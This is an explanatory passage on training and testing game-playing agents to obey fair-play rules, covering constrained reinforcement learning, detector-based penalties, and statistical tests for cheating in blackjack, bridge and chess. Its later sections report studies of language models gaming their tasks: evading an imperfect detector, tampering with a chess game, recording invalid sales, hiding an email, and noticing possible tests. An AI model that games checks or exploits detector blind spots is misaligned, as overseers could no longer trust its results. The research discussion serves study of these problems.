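Reshuffling doesn't help if the useful information lies in what other players choose to do. In the card game Hanabi, partners build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use a token to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in the partner's hand. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and the third such mistake ends the game.

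Suppose the red stack shows only the 1 and the agent can see no other red cards. Its partner names red, which picks out one card in the agent's hand. Nine red cards are unaccounted for: two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and the 5. Only a 2 can be played next, so taken literally, the hint means the card has a 2/9 chance of being playable. But the partners may also have a *convention*, which gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. If their convention is to name a colour only when the card can be played at once, the agent knows the card is playable. Agents that train together develop their own conventions. An organiser may consider these a private code, and they often fail when the partner trained separately.

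Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent to interpret past actions as if a fixed policy had produced them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) and *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) describe the procedure.

1. The designers choose a base policy π₀. For the first level, π₀ picks at random among the legal actions.
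2. A belief model estimates the hidden cards from the history of the game, on the assumption that π₀ chose every past action. It gives a deal *s* a probability proportional to P(*s*) × π₀(*a*₁) × π₀(*a*₂) × …, where P(*s*) is the chance of that deal and the other factors are the chances that π₀ would have taken each observed action with those cards.
3. The training program replaces the real hidden cards with a fictitious set drawn from this belief. It calculates what each possible action would be worth from there, assuming that both players use the policy now in training for the rest of the game.
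4. The agent learns from these values, and the result is the level-1 policy.
5. To train level 2, the designers put the level-1 policy in place of π₀ and repeat the procedure. Each later level uses the one before it.

At level 1, the agent assumes a random partner, which would be about equally likely to name red whatever the card's number. The corresponding factors cancel, and the belief depends on the literal content of the hint and the visible cards. The agent therefore values playing the card in the example as if it had a 2/9 chance of success, even if its actual partner names red only for playable cards. No convention can improve the agent's results in training, because the fictitious cards don't reflect the partner's reasons for giving the hint. At level 2, the agent assumes that a level-1 player gave the hint. That player chooses its hints for a purpose, so the choice now carries information.

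A hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the hand, and even a random hint reveals slightly more than its literal content. Fukushima and colleagues found that this has very little effect.

They measured conventions by how much less often an agent's plays failed than the literal information predicted. On that information, the cards that level-1 agents played had a 7.8% chance of failing, compared with 24.1% for level 5. The plays failed less often than predicted by 1.6 percentage points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5, which gives actual failure rates of about 6% and 2%. So the level-5 agents took what looked like much bigger risks but failed less often. A convention-free agent has to do without these plays or use more hints to make them safe.

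In return, the level-1 agent should depend much less on who its partner is. When Fukushima and Puphal paired five independently trained level-1 agents, their plays beat the literal prediction by 1.2 points, close to the 1.6 for a single model. These agents hardly use conventions, so an unfamiliar partner has few to misunderstand.

People are a harder case because they bring their own conventions. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 228 people played Hanabi with one of three hand-written programs. Two of the programs, Full and Intentional, chose hints by reasoning about what they wanted the person to do. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without reasoning this way. Judged by the literal information alone, the cards people played had roughly a 40% chance of failing with each program. The cards actually failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, but only 14.4%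 with the better of the other two. The contrast also appeared among people who had played with more than one program, although two participants supplied over half the plays. Outer did not use off-belief learning, but the danger is similar, in that people read an intention into a hint that the program chose for some other reason. Removing conventions from an agent may therefore make it fairer to opponents but a worse partner for people.

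Banning particular conventions has much less effect. Fukushima and Puphal blocked trained agents from making certain plays that relied heavily on conventions, so the agents took their next-best action instead. Blocking one type of play lowered the score little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several types together lowered the score by 1.84 points out of a possible 25, whereas the reductions from blocking each type separately added up to only 0.77. A list of banned conventions therefore has the same weakness as a list of forbidden attacks in StarCraft.

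An agent trained with off-belief learning can still remember what it has seen. A level-1 Hanabi agent keeps track of every visible card, and a blackjack agent trained this way would ignore the bets of a card counter at its table but could count cards itself. The organisers could extend the idea by drawing the fictitious cards from the permitted information alone. In the four-card game, training would then value the optional bet using a freshly drawn first card instead of the one the agent saw. Staking would be worth 0 after either colour, so the agent would have no incentive either to distinguish the colours or to treat them alike, and it might still stake more often after black by accident.

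## Training the agent to keep to the rule

Organisers who control an agent's training can discourage it from using forbidden information by reducing its reward for each violation. Unlike an action filter, this penalty changes the policy itself, so the agent can play without a filter after training. The training program can only penalise violations it recognises, so it needs a *detector*, a procedure for recognising them.

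### A limit on violations

The usual method is constrained reinforcement learning. The designers write a cost function, which charges the agent whenever it does something forbidden, and set a limit *d* on the expected total. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then looks for the policy that

maximises *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*,

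where *J*(π) is the expected reward and *C*(π) the expected cost. The training program turns the limit into a penalty of adjustable size, using a multiplier λ that is never negative, and works with the single quantity

*J*(π) − λ × (*C*(π) − *d*).

The procedure alternates between two steps. First it improves the policy with λ held fixed. Then it measures the policy's cost and raises λ if the cost is above the limit, or lowers λ if it is below. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this procedure to problems with hidden information, which include most card games.

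A fixed penalty would be simpler, but its size is hard to choose. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found in experiments that agents earning high rewards met the constraint only with a large penalty, which could ruin the behaviour of agents that earned little. Because rewards also grow as an agent improves, a penalty large enough for the end of training may be so large at the start that the agent learns only to avoid violations.

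In the four-card game, organisers who run the training can present the optional bet after each colour, read off the agent's two staking probabilities, and subtract the difference, times the multiplier λ, from the agent's reward. An agent that stakes only after black gains 1/6 unit per deal and loses λ to the penalty, so making the bet depend on the colour is profitable while λ is below 1/6.

Suppose the limit is 0.03, λ starts at 0, and each round adds 0.05 × (cost − 0.03) to λ. Suppose the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. At first its play depends fully on the first card, and λ rises by 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485 per round. After four rounds λ is 0.194, and the agent stops using the card. The cost is now 0, so λ falls by 0.0015 per round. After 19 more rounds it drops below 1/6, and the agent starts using the card again.

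In the long run the average cost settles at 0.03, as the organisers intended, but no single version of the agent has that cost. Each version either complies perfectly or exploits the card as fully as it can. Real training moves more gradually but can swing back and forth in the same way, so organisers have to test the version they mean to enter in the tournament and not rely on the average over training.

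A limit on the expected number of violations also lets the agent choose when to break the rule. If a blackjack agent is allowed to break the rule in 1% of rounds, the most profitable policy is to break it in the rounds where the card count is highest.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty in a setting simple enough to account for every violation. A simulated robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt. It should carry the dirt to a bin, but a cheap sensor rewards it for every cell that doesn't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug also earns the reward. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then penalized it 2 units each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. Trained with this penalty, the robot covered none and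 delivered two.

Osei describes the exploit as eliminated. That is true of the rug, but the paper's own accounts show one remaining violation, a patch that the robot picked up and never delivered. Recorded examples of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, also helped the penalty work. In an earlier version of the experiment, new experience gradually overwrote those examples, and the robot drifted back towards its old behaviour.

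The cost function in this experiment had no errors. Every patch that satisfied the sensor was either delivered or counted as a violation, so the sensor's total always equalled deliveries plus violations. If the program stopped each episode after *K* violations, deliveries could never fall more than *K* short of the sensor's total. Osei proves this but did not train an agent with this stopping rule. The proof holds because the designer knew both exploits and could see both happen.

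### When detection is rare

Suppose that exploiting a gap in the rules gains *g* per hand, that the detector catches it with probability *p*, and that the agent then pays a penalty *F*. The expected result of exploiting is *g* − *pF*, which is negative only if

*F* > *g*/*p*.

If breaking the rule gains the agent 0.015 units per hand and is caught once in 1,000 hands, the penalty must exceed 0.015 × 1,000 = 15 units. Taking back the winnings from the hand as well lowers this threshold only to 14.985 units.

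False alarms raise the minimum penalty needed to deter exploiting. If the detector also flags honestly played hands with probability *q*, honest play loses *qF* per hand on average, so exploiting is worse than honest play only if *F* > *g*/(*p* − *q*). No penalty works if the detector flags honest hands as often as exploiting ones. If it flags one honest hand in 2,000, the penalty must exceed 30 units instead of 15.

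Saunders based a proposal on this calculation in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The proposal addresses the informed oversight problem, which is how to judge work when the overseer cannot tell how the agent produced it. The overseer finds a method that detects forbidden actions with a probability above zero and makes the penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Jeremy Bentham had recommended the same for human offenders in 1789. In Saunders's example, an agent is asked to write an original essay using a library too large for the overseer to search. If the library holds 10,000 books and the overseer compares the essay with ten of them at random, the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detecting copying from one book. Copying is then unprofitable if the penalty is more than 1,000 times the gain.

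He also points out that an agent unsure which actions are forbidden might choose an obscure blog post over a more valuable essay on Shakespeare, because the essay could accidentally resemble many books. Such an agent also has an incentive to prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to find. Scaling the penalty to the true probability of detection would help, but nobody knows that probability exactly, so Saunders suggests using a lower bound. This still deters deliberate violations but punishes accidents too heavily. If the true probability is 1/1,000 and the lower bound is 1/5,000, the 15-unit penalty becomes 75.

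Saunders assumes that the agent correctly models how it will be rewarded, but most agents trained by reward do not calculate *g* − *pF*. They learn from the penalties they receive, which are rare. An agent has a 37% chance of using the exploit for 1,000 hands without a penalty, and training reinforces the exploit throughout.

Even after some penalties, the average result is a poor guide. After *n* exploiting hands, the agent's average typically lies two standard errors below zero only when

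*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)*F*² / (*pF* − *g*)².

The table gives *n* for several penalties, with *g* = 0.015 and *p* = 1/1,000. These values leave out the ordinary luck of the cards, which would make every *n* larger.

| Penalty | Expected result per exploiting hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.001 | about 1,020,000 |
| 20 | −0.005 | about 64,000 |
| 30 | −0.015 | about 16,000 |
| 150 | −0.135 | about 4,900 |

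A penalty just above the theoretical minimum is therefore nearly useless for training. Doubling it helps a lot, but no penalty brings the number of hands needed below about 4,000, because the agent has to receive about four penalties before the pattern is clear. Very large penalties can also fail, because some training programs clip rewards to a fixed range to keep learning stable. If the range is −1 to +1, a 16-unit penalty shrinks to 1 unit, and exploiting again earns a profit of 0.014 units per hand.

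The organisers could show the agent many recorded examples of exploiting together with their penalties. The agent would quickly learn that those methods are penalised, but perhaps not that unfamiliar ones are too. Where possible, it is better to check every hand during training. A casino can investigate only a few customers, but in a simulator the organisers can replay every decision with different earlier cards. This brings *p* close to 1, so a penalty slightly above *g* is enough, and the agent encounters it right away.

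### What the detector misses

Detection can also be rare because a detector always catches one kind of violation and never catches another. For the second kind, *p* is 0, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returns its solution with a test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes. It can also earn the reward by weakening the test or substituting an easier puzzle. The researchers gave the training program a detector that caught one kind of exploit and missed the others.

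Without a penalty, the model used the detectable exploit in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped using that exploit completely but used one of the undetectable exploits in about 26% of attempts, compared with 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty did not change this pattern. Anyone who relied on the detector would have recorded no violations and might have concluded that the model was honest.

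*Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced this version of the puzzle, found that a flat penalty worked well. It worked because the detector, unlike the one in Ward and colleagues' experiment, caught every exploit. Each exploit required the model to edit a file, so comparing the files before and after was enough to detect it. In blackjack, a detector that examines only bet sizes would be more like Ward and colleagues', because it would miss a card counter that varies only its moves.

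The detector's errors matter wherever they enter the training. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small counterexample for agents that train partly on a learned model's predictions. An unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, and a safe action has 0 for both. The model's training data doesn't include the violation, so it predicts a cost of 0 for either action. The program measures the true cost and raises the penalty multiplier λ without limit. But the penalty applied to the policy is λ times the *predicted* cost, which stays at 0, so the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action.

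The Countdown model found its detector's blind spots through trial and error alone. A capable language model may need little trial and error. According to OpenAI, several leading models have reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward, without special prompting. A model that does this could work out in advance which violations the grader is likely to miss.

Ward and colleagues' remedy keeps the detector but takes it out of the reward. They add two removable sets of neurons to the model.

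1. The model attempts the task with both sets switched on.
2. If the detector flags an attempt, training changes only the "forget" set. Otherwise it changes both.
3. In parallel, training on a separate task that has no exploits changes only the "retain" set.
4. After training, the researchers delete the "forget" set.

Because a flagged attempt keeps its reward, the model gains nothing by evading the detector. Before the deletion, it used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never used exploits of any kind, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before reinforcement learning. When the researchers repeated the procedure without sorting the attempts by whether the detector had flagged them, the finished model still exploited the task in about 22% of cases. The main experiment used a language model on short puzzles, so it is still unknown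 whether the method would remove card counting from a recurrent network, which might use the same memory for both counting and honest play.

Another method, inoculation prompting, is to tell a language model during training to use the exploit, and to leave that instruction out afterwards. *Countdown-Code* reports that this nearly eliminated exploits in the finished model, while Ward and colleagues found that it only reduced them.

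### Penalties for unsporting driving

Some norms are hard to detect because nobody has written them down precisely. Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, had to learn several such norms. Wurman and colleagues (2022) describe the agent in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

Drivers accept a little accidental contact, but stewards may penalise a driver who causes a serious collision. They judge each incident in context, partly by its effect on the cars involved. The game signalled to the agent when contact occurred, but not who was at fault. The researchers wrote formulas to assign blame from the circumstances of each collision, and penalised the agent when it was at fault under a formula. While the researchers were trying to make the formulas more accurate, judges and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive.

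A likely explanation is that the formulas missed some collisions that were the agent's fault. If contact gains the agent 1 unit and being blamed for a collision loses it 5, the agent comes out ahead on average whenever it is blamed for fewer than one in five contacts. It can therefore learn to arrange collisions that the formula attributes to the other driver but a steward would not.

For the final races, the researchers penalised the agent for every collision, regardless of fault, with extra penalties for the kinds of collision that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. A detector for collisions regardless of fault is simple and hard to fool. However, it is unfair that the agent is penalised when another driver hits it, and this could make the agent so cautious that opponents can take advantage of it. The penalties therefore have to allow competitive driving.

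The agents lost a team event against leading human players 86–70 in July 2021 and won the return event 104–52 in October. Sony AI had changed the network and the training between the two, so the scores do not measure how much the collision penalties slowed the agents. They do show that an agent penalised for every collision in training can still beat leading drivers. When a norm is vague, an organiser can likewise penalise a broader class of behaviour that is easy to observe, provided that the agent can still play well while avoiding it.

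### Staying close to human play

An agent can also pick up norms from records of human games, without anyone listing the norms. The designers first train a policy τ to imitate people. They then look for a policy that does well without moving far from τ, by maximising

expected reward − β × KL(π‖τ).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely choose. A larger β keeps π closer to τ. For a single decision, the best policy chooses each action *a* with probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/β), where *Q*(*a*) is the value of the action. This policy starts from the probabilities with which people choose each action and shifts them towards actions of higher value.

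In the four-card game, suppose that the people in the records staked half the time after either colour.

| Strength of anchor β | Stakes after black | Stakes after red | Gain per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 100% | 0% | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.155 |
| 1/3 | 73% | 27% | 0.077 |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 0.028 |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 0.009 |

The anchor reduces the dependence on the first card but never fully removes it. Meeting the tolerance of 0.03 would take a β of about 5.6. If the people in the records staked more often after black, the agent would too, however strong the anchor. Likewise, a blackjack agent anchored to the play of casino customers would pick up some card counting if some of those customers counted cards.

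The organisers should therefore remove exploits from the records before the agent learns from them. *Countdown-Code* supports this, though its examples came from a language model rather than people. When the researchers removed every exploiting example before the imitation stage, exploits stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed.

Most of the evidence on how anchoring affects strength comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each control a European power and need allies to win. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent without human data and found that its strategy was incompatible with the strategies of agents trained on human games. As in Hanabi, the agent had played only with copies of itself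 and had learned habits that others did not share.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an anchored method called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did while playing much better. Some planning ahead made the agent stronger without making its play less human, presumably because people plan too. But when the anchor becomes weak, the search for better moves starts to lead the agent away from human play.

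In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a later version against people, entering two agents with different anchor strengths in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. The agents finished first and third on a rating that accounts for opponents' strength. So in a game that depends on cooperation, an anchor of moderate strength need not make an agent weaker against people. In blackjack, an anchor would more clearly weaken the agent, because the dealer follows a fixed rule and playing like other customers brings no benefit.

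Anchoring an agent to human play also may not make it play fairly, because the agent keeps common human habits whether or not the organisers approve of them. For example, Diplomacy players routinely betray their allies, and an agent anchored to their games will learn to do the same, although this is acceptable in Diplomacy because everyone expects it.

### Language models at the chessboard

Organisers who admit a commercial language model usually cannot retrain it, so they can only write its instructions and rely on its existing training.

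In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) of Palisade Research tested what this training had produced. They told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them, and gave them command-line access to the computer that held the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of playing it. OpenAI's o3 did so in 88% of runs and o1-preview in 36%. Both are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Older models such as GPT-4o tampered with the game only when told that normal play would not work.

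Reinforcement learning on tasks with loopholes can produce this behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained to exploit such tasks also cheated in the chess test, which was not part of their training. The behaviour carried over only partly, since the models missed some shortcuts that seemed obvious to the researchers and exploited tasks outside programming to a limited extent.

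Critics of the chess experiment argue that altering a game file is cheating only when the people involved understand themselves to be playing chess. A programmer testing Stockfish might edit the position to see how it handles a lost game, and someone locked in a room until a chess program loses would be entitled to escape by any means. The models were told to win, encouraged to look around, and given access that no chess player has, so they might reasonably have treated the task as a puzzle about the computer.

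This is a good objection to calling the models dishonest based on the original instructions. The defenders reply that chess has well-known rules, but that does not settle whether those rules applied in the test. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. When other researchers repeated the test, o3 tried to tamper in 72% of runs with the original wording and in 12% when the instructions ended with "Please don't cheat". In another 24% of the runs with that request, it planned or hinted at an exploit without attempting one. When the instructions banned modifying the board, which is only one of the possible exploits, o3 tried to tamper in 25% of runs.

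Most of the tampering therefore depended on what the instructions left open, as the objection implies, but the remaining 12% is harder to excuse. Whatever the models understood, a tournament organiser who wants the rules of chess to apply should state this in the instructions, and any test of compliance should include the same statement.

### Eight settings in which models can exploit the task

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for similar behaviour across a wider range of tasks. They count an action as an exploit if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it.

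| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering the rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of an article that is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales |
| Programming, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that demands a wrong answer |
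| Programming, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, known scores | Choosing a wrong answer that will supposedly score well |
| Multiple choice, known rewards | Choosing a harmful action that brings a high reward |

The customer-service and email settings test whether the model's behavior depends on the circumstances. Leaving out the rating link once doesn't show this, so the researchers compare how often the model omits the link for each kind of customer. Because they count a negative difference as zero, an unbiased model would still score slightly above zero by chance.

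Every leading model tested exploited the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate of exploitation, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

To study the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers compared four pairs of models, in which the second model was a further-trained version of the first. In every pair, the second model's exploit rate was higher than the first's, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings, which resemble the tasks that developers often use for such training, and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects ability rather than inclination, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to exploit it.

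All six models that the researchers tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited more at high effort, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. However, the two Claude models had their highest, or equal highest, rates of exploiting with no reasoning.

Two changes to the instructions helped. One gave the model a permitted alternative to completing an impossible task, such as skipping the missing article. In the data-entry setting, this reduced the exploit rate to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. It had much less effect in the programming settings. Across the settings with impossible tasks, exploit rates fell sharply for the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

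The other change told the model not to use the particular exploit. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. The effect was largest in the sales setting, where the model starts the last day of the quarter $45,000 short of its quota and the only valid sale is worth $30,024. The original instructions call the quota its "top priority" and tell it to "avoid" large discounts, which a reader could take as a preference that the quota overrides. When the instructions said "never, under any circumstances", the invalid sales almost disappeared. In the programming settings, an equally explicit ban on writing code to fit particular tests had only a modest effect.

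Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues warn that such bans would probably work less well in practice, because they knew exactly which exploit to name. In very rare cases, they also found a model remarking that it might be being tested. They could have missed many other such remarks, because most developers hide or summarise their models' reasoning. A model that recognises a test may keep to the rules only during the test.

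## Testing for forbidden play from game records and replays

Organisers who have restricted or trained an agent still need to check that it obeys the rule, and organisers who admit someone else's agent may have only its play to judge from. Both can use five steps to test whether an agent obeys a rule on dependence.

1. Name the variable that the agent must not use, such as the Hi-Lo true count, before looking at the record.
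2. Compute its value at every decision, from the cards that had appeared by then.
3. Test whether the agent's actions follow the variable among decisions with the same permitted information.
4. Combine the strength of this evidence with the odds, before the test, that an agent of this kind breaks the rule.
5. Weigh the result against the costs of a wrong accusation and of a missed violation.

The condition in step 3 protects honest players whose bets depend on earlier cards only through the results of earlier rounds. For example, if the rule lets a gambler double his stake after a loss, the tester should compare only rounds that followed the same result.

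### How many hands a test needs

Suppose the tester accepts one false alarm per 1,000 honest players and wants a 90% chance of catching a violator. These choices correspond to *z*_α = 3.09 and *z*_β = 1.28 standard deviations on the bell curve.

The four-card game shows why step 3 uses actions rather than winnings. An agent that exploits the first card stakes after black and passes after red. An agent that ignores the first card matches this pattern in half of all deals, however often it stakes. It has a 1/1,024 chance of matching ten times in a row, so ten deals are enough to tell the two agents apart. A tester who looked only at winnings would need about 340 deals, because the exploiting agent gains only 1/6 unit per deal from the optional bet, while luck moves the result by about 0.7 units.

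The difference is much greater in blackjack. To detect a difference δ in average winnings, when one hand's result has a standard deviation σ, the tester needs about

*n* = [(*z*_α + *z*_β) × σ/δ]² hands.

With equal bets, σ is about 1.15 units per hand. Telling a player with a 1% edge from one who loses 0.5% means detecting a difference of 0.015 units per hand, which takes (4.37 × 1.15/0.015)² ≈ 112,000 hands.

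Even that figure is optimistic, because a card counter gets most of her gain from varying her bets, and large bets add more random variation than profit. If she bets fifty times the minimum at high counts, as in van der Genugten's simulation, and does so in a fifth of rounds, it would take roughly 800,000 rounds to distinguish her from a player who makes bets of the same sizes at random.

Testing whether the bets follow the count is far quicker. If the correlation between them is ρ, the number of hands is about

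*n* = [(*z*_α + *z*_β)/artanh(ρ)]² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the random error in a correlation almost the same size whatever the correlation is.

| What the tester measures | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| Winnings: a 1% edge against a 0.5% loss | about 112,000 |
| Correlation of 0.05 between bet and count | about 7,600 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | about 470 |
| Correlation of 0.7 | about 30 |

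The counter who jumps to fifty times the minimum would have a correlation of about 0.7, so a single shoe could raise strong suspicion. The tester doesn't need to know her exact counting scheme. If her weights have a correlation of 0.96 with Hi-Lo, a true correlation of 0.2 looks like 0.192, and the test takes about 510 hands instead of 470. But this test can't detect a counter who varies only her moves. The tester would have to look at how she plays hands such as 16 against a ten.

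These formulas treat each hand as separate evidence, which is wrong for hands from the same shoe. The count changes slowly, so a high count in one round usually means a high count in the next. An honest player's bets can also drift, for example as he grows bolder during an evening. If a run of large bets happens to coincide with a run of high counts, ten rounds may agree because of a single coincidence. The number of hands then has to rise by a factor of about

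1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*_count × *r*_bet,

where *m* is the number of rounds per shoe and each *r* is the average correlation between two rounds of the same shoe. With eight cards per round and three quarters of a six-deck shoe dealt, *m* is about 29 and *r*_count about 0.5. If *r*_bet is only 0.1, the factor is 2.4, and the 470 hands become about 1,100. If *r*_bet is 0.3, they become about 2,400, and the 7,600 hands become about 40,000. Winnings from equal bets are much less affected, because the luck of each hand swamps the slow change in the odds.

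The tester can avoid estimating these correlations by repeatedly and randomly pairing the bets from each shoe with the counts from another. The result meets the 1-in-1,000 standard if at most one random pairing in 1,000 gives a correlation as high as the real one. This requires at least seven shoes, because six allow only 720 pairings.

### An alleged code in bridge

After the bidding in bridge, one defender plays the first card, called the lead. His partner wants to know whether he holds high cards in the same suit. A pair may agree to signal this by their choice of card, if they disclose the agreement, but not by how they place the card on the table.

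Opponents of the professional bridge pair Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes alleged that they signalled their holdings through the orientation of the cards they led. In the alleged code, a vertical lead meant that the player held an ace, king or queen in the suit, and a horizontal lead meant that the player did not, except when the player held no other card in the suit. Nobody disputes that the pair placed some leads vertically and others horizontally. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (Boonstra and Meester, 2025) analyses 85 leads, of which 83 matched the code and 45 were horizontal.

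They compare two hypotheses using a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the pair used the code and followed it correctly with probability *p*, the probability of the observed sequence is

*p*⁸³ × (1 − *p*)²,

which is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for *p* = 0.9. If the orientation had nothing to do with the cards, each lead was horizontal with some fixed probability *q*. Boonstra and Meester treat every value of *q* as equally likely, so the probability is

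∫₀¹ *q*⁴⁵(1 − *q*)⁴⁰ d*q*,

or about 4.0 × 10⁻²⁷. Dividing the first number by the second gives 3.95 × 10²⁰. The paper prints about 4 × 10¹⁹, which appears to be a slip in the exponent. The evidence is overwhelming on either figure.

The ratio grows with *p* only up to *p* = 83/85, where it peaks at about 2 × 10²², so Boonstra and Meester's remark that a higher *p* would make it even larger holds only up to that point. The ratio then falls, reaching 0 at *p* = 1, because a pair that never made mistakes could not have produced two mismatches.

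A likelihood ratio still has to be combined with the odds before the test:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Confusing the likelihood ratio with the posterior odds is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Boonstra and Meester suppose that a pair cheats in this way with prior probability ψ and that there are *M* useful codes. If a cheating pair would choose this code with probability at least 1/*M*, the prior odds are at least ψ/(*M*(1 − ψ)). Even with ψ = 1/10,000 and *M* = 1,000, the posterior odds are about 4 × 10¹³ to 1.

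This calculation doesn't rule out every innocent explanation. A player might place leads from strong suits vertically out of unconscious habit, and those leads would match the code just as well. To show that the orientation was a signal, the tester would also need evidence that the partner acted on it.

A second case in the same paper shows how much the result can depend on the innocent hypothesis. In 2017, players on the Houston Astros baseball team watched a camera feed of the opposing catcher's hand signals and banged a trash can to tell the batter which type of pitch was coming. In two games with 267 pitches and 85 bangs, 201 pitches matched a simple code. Boonstra and Meester report a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10³⁰, assuming that innocent banging would accompany at most 10% of pitches. Under the assumption they used for bridge, that every rate is equally likely, the same formula gives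 only about 1.2 × 10⁸. Most of the larger figure therefore comes from the number of bangs rather than their agreement with the pitches. Similarly, a tester who suspects a blackjack agent of counting cards should compare it with a player who varies his bets for some other reason, because any variation would look like counting when compared with a player who never varies them.

### Searching for a code

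Suppose a tester has ten leads and tries 1,000 different codes on them. If an innocent player places each lead horizontally half the time, each code has a 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten. If the codes behave independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one matches all ten. The likelihood ratio for that code would be 0.9¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ ≈ 357, which is too small to make up for the 1,000 codes tried.

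Several experts in the bridge case argued that the leads used to identify the code could not also count as evidence for it. Boonstra and Meester reply that the prior odds already account for this. Dividing 357 by 1,000 gives 0.36, so on balance the perfect match does not favour cheating. For the real case, they argue that *M* must be small, because a useful code has to help the players and be practical at the table. A code that revealed only who held the two of clubs would rarely help, and players would be unlikely to use one whose meaning changed between odd and even deals and depended on queens in other suits.

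Their reply is convincing for human players, and with 85 leads even a very large *M* would not matter. But the reply relies on human limits that a network does not share. A network can follow the odd-and-even code as easily as the simple one, so nobody can put a small upper limit on *M* for a learned agent.

A safer method is to look for the code in one part of the record and test it in another. If ten leads suggest a code, an innocent player has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it on all of the next ten, however many codes the tester tried first. Each shoe or game must stay whole within one part, because dependence within it would otherwise carry a coincidence from one part to the other.

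### Engine help in chess

In chess, the suspected variable is the choice of an *engine*, a program that plays far better than any person. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, designed the system that FIDE, the international chess federation, uses to detect engine help. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, explains that it estimates a probability for each legal move from the engine's valuation of the moves and the player's skill. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the resulting score:

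*z* = (Σ*m*ᵢ − Σ*r*ᵢ)/√(Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)).

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the player chose the engine's first choice in position *i* and 0 otherwise, and *r*ᵢ is the probability that an honest player of the same skill would do so. If every *r*ᵢ is 0.5, an honest player should match the engine in 50 of 100 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Seventy matches would give *z* = 4.

FIDE first runs a quick screening test based on a player's rating. According to *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), the expected match rate rises only from 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800. The full test, which takes hours per game, then accounts for the actual positions. It most often shows that a suspicious player faced positions where the best move was unusually obvious.

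Regan's published error rates give the chance that an honest player reaches each score:

| Score | Odds against an honest player reaching it |
|---|---|
| *z* = 3 | about 750 to 1 |
| *z* = 4 | about 32,000 to 1 |
| *z* = 4.5 | about 300,000 to 1 |
| *z* = 5 | about 3,500,000 to 1 |

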